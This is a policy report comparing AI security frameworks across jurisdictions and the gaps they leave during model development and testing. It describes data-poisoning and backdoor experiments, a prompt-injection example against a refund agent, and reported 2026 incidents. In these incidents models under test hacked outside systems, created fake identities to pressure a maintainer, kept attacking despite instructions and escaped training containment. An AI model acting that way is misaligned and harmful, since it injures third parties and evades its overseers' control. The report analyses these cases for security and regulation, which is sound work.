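Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on two years of card payments labelled as legitimate or fraudulent, and wants to protect both the fine-tuned model and the payment records. For this example, the table compares the British Code, on which the ETSI standard builds, with NIST's outline for using and fine-tuning predictive AI.

| Stage | British Code | NIST outline |
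|---|---|---|
| Before training | Work out the threats; re-test the downloaded model; justify using it if it is poorly documented | Assumes the bank already has a security programme and NIST's moderate set of controls; adds an analysis of threats to the model and data |
| Fine-tuning | Use a separate environment; keep an inventory of models and data; check and clean the data | Give the training pipeline its own identity; record libraries, settings and model architecture; monitor all use of the data |
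| Testing | Test security before deployment, preferably with independent testers | Set quality measures, including resistance to known attacks, and don't deploy a model that fails them |
| Production | Limit the rate of outside queries; log what users and the system do | Test whether queries can extract training data; watch for abnormal activity |
| Updates | Treat a major update as a new model and test it again | Analyse the effects of even minor changes; scan again after significant ones |
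| Retirement | Delete the model's data and settings securely, and involve the data custodian | No retirement phase; the ordinary controls cover wiping disks |

The British Code is better at allocating work and covers the whole life of the model, but NIST's outline is more useful to a system administrator who needs to know what to change right away, so a bank could sensibly use both. The Code's division of labour would also fill a gap that NIST acknowledges. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users during an incident among the matters still to clarify.

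Neither document guarantees that the bank would catch a patient attacker. A fraudster might make hundreds of small payments that nobody disputes. The bank would then label them honest, and the next version of the model would learn to classify similar payments as honest. The Code requires fresh data checks when the bank revises the model in response to feedback, and NIST's outline recommends automated monitoring for poisoning attempts. But the bank chooses the checks and the alarm thresholds, and each payment looks normal on its own.

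### Where the frameworks are thin

The lifecycle mapping that Batzolis and colleagues published in August 2026 helps explain why early stages get less scrutiny. The researchers assigned each provision they took from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 to the stage where the regulated activity happens. They then sorted the provisions into those that shape a decision, such as which data to collect, and those that produce evidence, such as logs.

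There are 33 provisions in the study tied to a particular part of the lifecycle. Of the 11 that apply while a developer gathers data and builds a model, ten shape decisions. All 22 that apply later produce evidence. A company could therefore have complete paperwork for a model even though no outsider ever examined its training data. According to the study, when a data team hands a dataset to the team that trains the model, no outside body checks that the records are complete, and later tests can't fully make up for missing ones.

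The exact numbers deserve less weight than the general pattern. They come from a table that the researchers call a representative excerpt. It omits Article 15 of the AI Act and includes Article 55 only for its duty to test models against attack, not for its duty to secure them. The count also conflicts with the text, which describes the Act's rules for general-purpose models as producing evidence. Two of those rules are among the 11 early provisions, but only one of the 11 is counted as producing evidence.

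The study also goes too far in calling enforcement "absent" at the early stages. Authorities will be able to fine the provider of a high-risk system for breaking the AI Act's rules on training data, but they mostly lack a way to see a violation while it is happening. Batzolis and colleagues expect the pattern to hold even if others classify some provisions differently. An ethics paper by Catapang (2026) in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* offers some support, since it also finds the Act clearest at deployment and less prescriptive about data preparation. The mapping will need an update once NIST replaces its framework.

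### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Government purchasing is the most direct way for voluntary guidance to become binding. American law already requires federal agencies to apply the controls in SP 800-53 to their own systems, and cloud companies that sell to them must show that they meet a version of the same controls. NIST's overlays will be optional, and it invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. But an agency could write an overlay into a contract, which would bind the supplier. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress also told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires.

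In Europe, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law that standard supports. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a full European standard, but it isn't harmonised under the AI Act, and the Estonian standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation for it. A different standard, the draft prEN 18282, is meant to support Article 15 of the Act. A company that has adopted EN 304 223 will have done much of the practical work, but can't rely on it as proof of compliance.

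Private contracts can also make voluntary standards binding. A hospital could require its AI supplier to follow EN 304 223 or hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and sue or end the contract if the supplier doesn't. This works best when the customer has bargaining power. A small firm that rents access to a leading model usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, so contracts may do least to secure leading models, which are the most worth stealing.

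Guidance can also become the standard for judging whether a company took reasonable care. The accountancy firm KPMG (2026) expects that regulators and others may use NIST's Cyber AI Profile this way. The profile is still a preliminary draft, however, so a company could fairly object that NIST might change it.

Insurers can turn advice into a condition of cover. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack, because the customer, International Control Services, had wrongly stated that it used multifactor login to protect its servers. The customer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could ask similar questions about AI, but it needs answers that it can check after a loss. It could easily check whether a training pipeline had its own account, but it would find it much harder to establish whether a company's protection of its weights was "proportionate".

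## How do China, South Korea, Singapore and Japan treat model security?

China has binding rules for the networks that models run on and detailed tests of model outputs. South Korea requires risk management for models trained with the most computing power, while Singapore and Japan rely mainly on advice. Unlike California's SB 53, their main AI laws do not specifically protect model weights, although China's general duties provide some of the same protection.

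### China's Cybersecurity Law

China amended its 2016 Cybersecurity Law for the first time in October 2025. The changes, which took effect on 1 January 2026, include a new Article 20 on AI. In a translation of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building up training data and computing power, and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". It places no requirements on developers. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article belongs to a chapter on general actions by the state, so it signals that rules may follow.

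The binding duties are older and do not mention AI. Article 23 requires network operators to prevent data on their networks from being "leaked, stolen, or tampered with". Weights on a company's servers are data on a network, so the article, read naturally, covers both stealing and altering them. It should also cover models in training, because a training cluster is a network. Operators must name the people responsible for security, guard against intrusion, keep logs for at least six months, and use measures such as backups and encryption. Under Article 27 they must also have an emergency plan and report incidents to the authorities.

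Five ranks determine how strong the protection must be, based on the harm a successful attack would do. An attack at rank 1 would harm only particular people or organisations, while one at rank 5 would pose an exceptionally severe threat to national security. RAND's five levels are instead based on the attacker's capability. A Chinese company whose stolen model would hurt only its own business could therefore have a low rank even if foreign spies were trying to steal it. Article 23 does not assign frontier models to any rank.

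The amendment raised the fines for breaching these duties. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum for an ordinary network operator rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the failure has grave consequences, such as a large-scale data leak. Operators of critical infrastructure can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is still small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

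### What the generative AI standard measures

China's most detailed requirements for models are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The companies that helped draft it include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek. It covers generative AI services offered to the public, so a model that a company uses only internally falls outside it. The text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets these pass marks:

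| What the provider or assessor checks | Size of the check | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
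| The model's answers | At least 1,000 test questions by hand, and at least 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, pornography, defamation and copyright infringement. The list does not include theft of the model or tampering with it.

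These samples would do little to catch data poisoning. Suppose an attacker hides 250 poisoned documents among 10 million. A random sample of 4,000 would contain on average

4,000 × 250 / 10,000,000 = 0.1

poisoned documents, so about nine samples in ten would contain none. The software check covers at least a tenth of the data and would probably include around 25 of them. But it looks for forbidden content, and a document that teaches a model to respond to a secret phrase can be perfectly polite.

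A few clauses do protect the model. Providers must regularly audit the code and software components they use, inspect the model for backdoors, and deal with any they find. They must monitor inputs for injection attacks and attempts to steal data. They must separate the computers that train models from those that serve users, either physically or through measures such as separate virtual networks. This makes it harder for someone who breaks into the public service to reach unreleased models.

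The duty to look for backdoors is more specific than the EU Code's instruction to check training data for signs of tampering. But the suggested assessment is weaker than the duty, because the assessor reviews the provider's technical plans and inspection records and does not independently test the model for backdoors. The standard does not specifically require providers to encrypt weights, track copies of them or limit which employees can access them.

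The Chinese word *anquan* in the standard's title can mean "safety" or "security". The drafters' English title uses "security", but the translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate attacks. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) concludes that China's generative AI standards chiefly reflect leaders' concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also calls control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far.

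The catalogue entry for the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes the standard as "Recommended", so it is formally optional. It has more force in practice because it supports the official filing of services that could shape public opinion. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require these services to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities, so a provider that ignored the standard would have to satisfy officials in some other way. CSET questions how closely companies will follow it while they are rushing to release new models.

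### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, is advice. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, released it with the national computer emergency response centre. It builds on a 2024 version that divided risks into those inherent in AI and those that arise from its use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes three main additions:

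- a third class of risks, for wider effects on society such as job losses;
- five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used;
- guidance arranged by stage of the lifecycle, where the first version arranged it by type of organisation.

The framework's most relevant new material on model security concerns open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. The framework warns that a flaw in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. It proposes only that the assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened". It also discusses loss of human control over AI and suggests circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations.

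Chinese officials can turn such advice into rules quickly. TC260 drafted a plan for supporting standards within four months of the first framework, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Version 2.0 is no longer current, since Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* was reporting on a version 3.0 by 23 September 2026.

### China's export controls on models

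On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, AI agents and computing clusters. In Announcement No. 48 (2026), the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry invited comments on the list until 15 November. Companies already have to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology. This requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and includes exports that were already under way. It covers sales of the technology, licences to use it abroad, and cases where its owner comes under foreign control.

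The proposal would prohibit some exports and restrict others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited group would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or key infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but would not stop foreigners from querying it through an interface. By contrast, the US Commerce Department's June controls on two Anthropic models barred even queries by foreigners.

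Like American export rules, these controls do not make a model harder to steal. They also exempt technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, which matters because Chinese developers publish many of their best models. It is less clear how the controls would treat a new model whose developer wants to publish the weights, since an open licence also allows use abroad. Concordia AI writes in a headline that the controls are "not the end of open weight", and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Beijing may introduce graded rules for such models.

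### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained using more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree and also used in the American state laws. The decree limits this to systems that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

Companies with such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle. They must also have a risk-management system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The article does not mention weights, theft or cybersecurity. A company could reasonably treat theft of its model as one of these risks, and the ministry could press it to do so, but a company that considered only harmful answers would not clearly be breaking the law.

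The reference to the whole lifecycle suggests that the duties begin before release. But the Act defines an AI developer as a business that develops AI *and provides it*, so a company that only uses its model internally might not be covered. The EU's Article 55 is similarly unclear.

The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to correct a violation. A company that fails to comply with Article 32 can be fined only if it then disobeys a correction order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. For a developer that can afford 10^26 operations, the correction order and the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

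### Singapore and Japan

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a longer companion guide of practical measures. Both are voluntary. The guidelines cover planning and design, development, deployment, operation and end of life. They advise organisations to assess risks first, check suppliers, protect models and data as valuable assets, secure the development environment, monitor inputs and outputs, and dispose of models and data properly. Their coverage is similar to that of the British Code of Practice.

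In October 2025 the agency published a draft addendum on AI agents, which can use software tools and act with little supervision. The addendum recommends tracing an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could interfere, then adding controls at those points. For example, if an assistant reads customers' emails and can issue refunds, an instruction hidden in an email could pass through the model to the payment system. The company might therefore cap the refunds the agent can issue and require a person to approve larger ones. These controls protect the customer's money and data more than the model, whose weights the agent may never access. On 22 January 2026 another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary governance framework for agents, which also recommends limiting their powers in advance and keeping people accountable for what the agents do.

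Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the Act contains no penalties. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance. More practical advice, all of it voluntary, comes from the official *AI Guidelines for Business*, which list security among their principles, and from a red-teaming guide published by Japan's AI Safety Institute.

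### The four compared

| | Are weights protected by name? | Do duties begin before release? | Does anyone inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No, but the Cybersecurity Law protects network data in general | Yes, for networks; the standard also covers training data for public services | Cyberspace, telecoms and police authorities supervise networks; officials handle the filing of public services |
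| South Korea | No | Probably, for companies that provide AI to others | The science ministry can investigate |
| Singapore | No; voluntary guidelines list models among the assets to protect | No binding duty, but the advice starts at planning | Nobody checks compliance with the guidelines |
| Japan | No | No binding duty | No routine inspection; the government can study cases of harm |

China has the strongest legal basis for requiring a developer to secure an unreleased model, because its network security duties apply regardless of what the network holds. Its AI-specific checks, though, concentrate on content. The standard that assessors use sets a numerical pass mark for a chatbot's political answers but none for protecting its weights from theft.

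South Korea could close much of its gap without a new law, because Article 32 lets the science ministry specify how companies must manage risk. The ministry could list theft and tampering among the risks companies must assess. Singapore and Japan would need to write their advice into legislation, licences or government contracts to make it binding on developers.

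## What do the rules leave uncovered while a model is being developed?

Before a model is released, the rules protect its weights better than anything else. The EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws cover weights that the public cannot download, which should include those of a partly trained model. These rules contain much less about the methods, data and software used to produce the weights, about how a company uses a model before selling it, and about companies that are not regulated developers.

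### Training methods, code and data

The strictest measures against theft in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), such as the register of copies, the encryption and the alerts, apply only to a model's parameters, or weights. The Code requires background checks only for people who could reach the weights or the systems that control access to them, so an engineer who writes the training code but can reach neither needs no check. The glossary defines the exfiltration of weights to include a model's "associated assets", but Appendix 4 contains no specific measure against stealing those assets. They are covered only by the general measures that protect everything on the company's network, such as multi-factor login.

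The state laws name only weights. In California, developers would apparently not even have to report a theft of training methods alone. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the incidents that developers must report there, and the only one involving theft is unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury.

If a rival stole a method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, it would save $100 million on a training run budgeted at $200 million, and would save again on every later model. RAND's guidance on the develop stage recommends restricting access to code repositories and training environments by role. A law could require the same, and developers could use the access systems they already have for weights.

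The best argument against such a law is that trade-secret law already covers the theft of confidential methods. In both the United States and the EU, a company can sue someone who steals its methods if it took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Researchers also carry much of the know-how in their heads, so a strict rule could stop them from changing jobs or publishing their work, including work on safety.

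A lawsuit is little use against a foreign intelligence service, and it comes after the theft. But a criminal gang could run stolen weights and could do little with a stolen training method, so the theft of a method puts the public at less risk. Together, these points favour extending the rules only to code and written descriptions of methods at the few companies that foreign states are likely to target. China's Cybersecurity Law already covers such files because it protects any data on a network.

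### Poisoned data

The EU Code directs developers to check training data for signs of tampering, but it doesn't specify how much data to check, what method to use, or what to do if they find any. Two recent experiments suggest that such a check might catch little tampering.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They generally gave larger models proportionally more text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document combined an ordinary passage with a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it met the phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The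 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The new result suggests that a model's size offers little protection. But gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and these models had not had the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as Souly and colleagues continued training the model on clean data.

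A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor through every stage of training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix. From these documents, the agent learned to download and run an attacker's program whenever it encountered a file path containing the word "anthropic".

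The finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard ability tests, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one, so these tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

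The two results do not prove that 250 documents could plant a dangerous backdoor in a frontier model. Hu and colleagues used 100 million tokens of poison in their main experiment, about 240 times as much as the earlier study's 250 documents contained. Their largest model still issued the command on some prompts when they cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens, but neither study tested a model near frontier size. The attacker's documents would also have to get past the developer's filters.

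Preventing backdoors matters because they are difficult to remove. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which proposes rewriting training text to neutralise any poison in it, notes that nobody yet knows how to effectively remove backdoors that deployed models learned during fine-tuning.

### Compromised software

The EU Code requires developers to update software regularly and review the security of any interface that reaches the weights, but it does not require them to check where software components come from. An attacker who took over a widely used library could therefore send out malicious code as a routine update, and a developer that promptly installed it would be following the Code. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fill this gap because it covers products on the market, not private training clusters.

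Lawmakers could require developers to record where every dataset and software component came from, test new software before it reaches the training cluster, and keep earlier versions of the model in case they need to restore one. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) already requires such records for public training data. Monitoring training runs, as RAND recommends, might reveal clumsy tampering, but a few hundred malicious documents among billions would probably barely change the training loss, a running measure of the model's errors.

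Rules could reasonably require developers to keep records of their training data, even though records covering billions of web pages would be expensive. Without them, a developer may be unable to tell which models a newly discovered attack has affected. Developers can fairly object to publishing the records, which would show attackers where to plant material, and to a duty to find all poisoned content, which would be impossible to meet because no reliable test for it exists.

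### Models in internal use

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them.

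According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones, and some can change code or launch training runs. An insider who misused such a model, or a model that misbehaved by itself, could corrupt the next model before anyone outside the company knew the first one existed. An internal model's weights still count as unreleased, so the rules on theft apply, but there is a gap in the rules on what the company does with the model.

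It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal use. The Act covers general-purpose models that a provider places on the market. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which could include internal use. But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. A company whose unreleased model writes code for its commercial products would struggle to claim an exemption, while one that only runs experiments with its model has a better case. Pistillo thinks the Act could cover most internal use of such models but calls the question open.

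Whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market also affects what the AI Office learns. Kwon and Casper assume that the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on sale, so for an internal model the Office would mainly receive the high-level Framework and reports of serious incidents. If internal use does count, the Model Report could be due before that use begins.

The American state laws address internal use more directly. In California, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York's law is nearly identical on these points. Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses:

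- The developer must review its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.
- The state receives summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law provides a way to verify them.
- The developer decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose.

For example, a company might assess a model in January, then retrain it a little every day in February and give it new tools. By March the model could be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. The company might mention this in its next quarterly summary, but only in its own words.

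Kwon and Casper argue that an internal system should face the same requirements as a comparable public one. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view. One option is to apply the requirements once a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Another is to apply them once the computing power used to run a model passes a set threshold, which is easier to verify but a cruder measure of risk.

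Developers can object that a broad rule could burden ordinary research, because every experiment involves some internal use, and that a regulator with details of every unreleased model would be worth hacking. Kwon and Casper reply that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle confidential information. That answers the secrecy objection fairly well, if the AI regulator can secure its own systems. The objection about research is harder to answer, and is a reason to apply the rule only once a company starts to depend on the model's work.

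### Developers below the thresholds

Computing power and revenue determine who has to protect a model, so some strong models fall outside the rules. The developers in this table are invented. Each sells its model in the EU and all three states and has no other model of similar size.

| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $40 million in revenue; model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Must secure the model | Must report critical safety incidents, but need not describe its weight security |
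| Company with $10 billion in revenue; model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations | Must secure the model | No duties |
| Start-up with an efficient model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations | No security duty under Article 55, unless the Commission designates the model | No duties |

Better training methods widen this gap. Suppose a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is covered in all three states. A developer with methods twice as efficient could match that model with 6 × 10^25 operations and avoid the state laws, though its methods would need to be more than 12 times as efficient to fall below the EU's threshold. The developer might steal such methods, and it could also save computing power by distilling another company's model.

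The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The state laws contain no such power, although California must review its definitions every year. The obvious extension would be to regulate any model that shows dangerous abilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

Small firms might be unable to afford tests of their models' abilities, let alone defences against organised crime. These heavy fixed costs would favour the largest developers and could shut out start-ups. Lawmakers could keep the computing threshold as an early trigger, since developers can calculate a model's computing use before training. They could then add a test of ability at the end of training for models that come close to the threshold. The revenue threshold is harder to defend for weight security, because a start-up that can pay for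 10^26 operations can probably also afford to encrypt the model's weights.

### Cloud and data-centre operators

Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, whose staff run the buildings and may administer the machines that hold the weights. But Article 55 applies only to the model's provider, and the state laws only to the developer. The EU Code requires signatories to restrict entry to data centres and inspect them for intruders, but it doesn't bind an operator that hasn't signed. The developer therefore has to secure the operator's cooperation by contract, and a small developer may have little bargaining power.

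A direct duty on operators would put responsibility on the company that controls physical access and the hardware. It could also protect several developers at once, since a break-in at one large operator could expose more than one model. China's Cybersecurity Law already places its duties on whoever operates the network.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors, already requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents. The United States has no comparable federal law covering all cloud companies. Cloud and data-centre operators may not know which of their customers' files are model weights, and telling more of their staff would create a new risk. Confidential computing would reduce the need to trust those staff, but the Code does not always require it.

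A workable rule would let the developer identify itself to a few cleared people at the operator, and the operator would then have to provide a specified level of protection. Ordinary cloud customers would not have to pay for defences designed for frontier models.

### Why so many duties wait for release

Kwon and Casper trace the gap in rules on internal use to product-safety law, which assumes that development ends before use begins, that the danger comes from customers' use, and that duties start when a product enters the market. The same assumptions help explain the other gaps. Lawmakers focused on the finished model and the company that sells it, so they paid less attention to its ingredients, its internal users and the owners of the machines. Release is also a convenient point for duties to begin because it is public. A regulator may not know that an internal model exists, in which case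 it cannot ask about it.

By the time a model is released, a spy may have copied its training code, poisoned documents may have shaped its weights, and the model may have done months of work on its successor. The duties to protect unreleased weights start before release, as does the EU's duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the threshold. Lawmakers could use that notification to trigger duties on data records, software checks and hosting before the training run begins.

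## What do the rules leave uncovered while a model is being tested?

The rules on testing mostly cover how thoroughly evaluators should examine a model, not how securely. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give evaluators deep access, and the American state laws require large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators. No binding rule specifies how to build a test environment that prevents the model from harming anyone outside it. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta acted against real systems while their developers or outside evaluators were training or testing them.

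### Why testing is a security problem of its own

Evaluators want to know the most a model can do, but the safeguards on a public product can hide this. For example, a filter that blocks hacking requests could make a dangerous model look harmless. Evaluators therefore often ask developers to switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" version. They may also give the model software tools, many hours of running time and sometimes an internet connection.

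An intruder who takes over an evaluator's account can use the model without its safeguards, even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. The evaluator's files are sensitive too, since they may contain secret test questions and details of weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed.

The model under test is also a risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes its April 2026 experiment in *Updates on AISI's work*. An AI agent in one of the institute's sandboxes identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

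Configuration errors have let models break into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The same outside partner built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Anthropic reported three of the cases in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth, which dated from January, in August. Meta disclosed a similar case that month. According to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a Meta model in development hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test.

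### The British institute's July test

UK AISI's own incident happened in July 2026, while it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to solve a hacking challenge. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, gives the results of 122 runs with seven models.

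| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from the runs, but acknowledged that several came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

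The behaviour began on 25 July, but nothing was monitoring the test itself, so the first security alert came from general network monitoring on 28 July. The institute stopped every run within about an hour of that alert. No model broke out of its sandbox, so a rule that only required a sandbox would not have prevented the attack.

AISI partly blamed its own choices. Some runs had a faulty task description, which led the model to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules, and the instructions did not tell models to leave outsiders alone. But clearer instructions might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's running summary of its work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer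 was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, although it usually answered, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The replays were simulations, and a model that suspects this may behave differently, so these rates may not apply to live systems. The rates are still a good reason not to rely on a model's obedience to contain it. Mythos 5 also often argued, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might accept that excuse, but a network block works whatever the model's reasons. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

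AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of the work. Its cyber tests no longer have open internet access as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI is also sharing the transcripts with the evaluator METR for an independent review. Anthropic separately signed an agreement with METR to investigate the four earlier cases, initially for eight weeks, and gave METR access to transcripts and staff.

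### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after its models attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported that under OpenAI's new procedure for stopping runs, monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

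On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to be closed, and asked an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the August procedure applied to this run, staff exceeded its time limit by about two hours.

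OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one. The incident happened in training, but it also matters for testing because OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* applies the same containment measures to both. When the company had its strongest models attack those measures, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated.

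OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new arrangements. Frontier training has no live internet access, models continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is far better than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the order, and in September the step after the alert failed even though the alert worked.

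### Did any law require a report or a change?

Probably no rule required anyone to report the incident in the British test. Britain has no AI law that required AISI to report it or change its methods. California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger, not its developer, and AISI found no harm. The EU's Code requires signatories to report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, but a failed attack that hurt nobody might not count as serious.

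OpenAI's September incident comes closer to being reportable under Californian law, because the model got around its own developer's restrictions. But the model would also have had to use deception and show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a developer could reasonably argue that a single conversation with a chatbot showed neither. No law appears to have required the pause or the new containment, unless OpenAI had promised such measures in its published framework.

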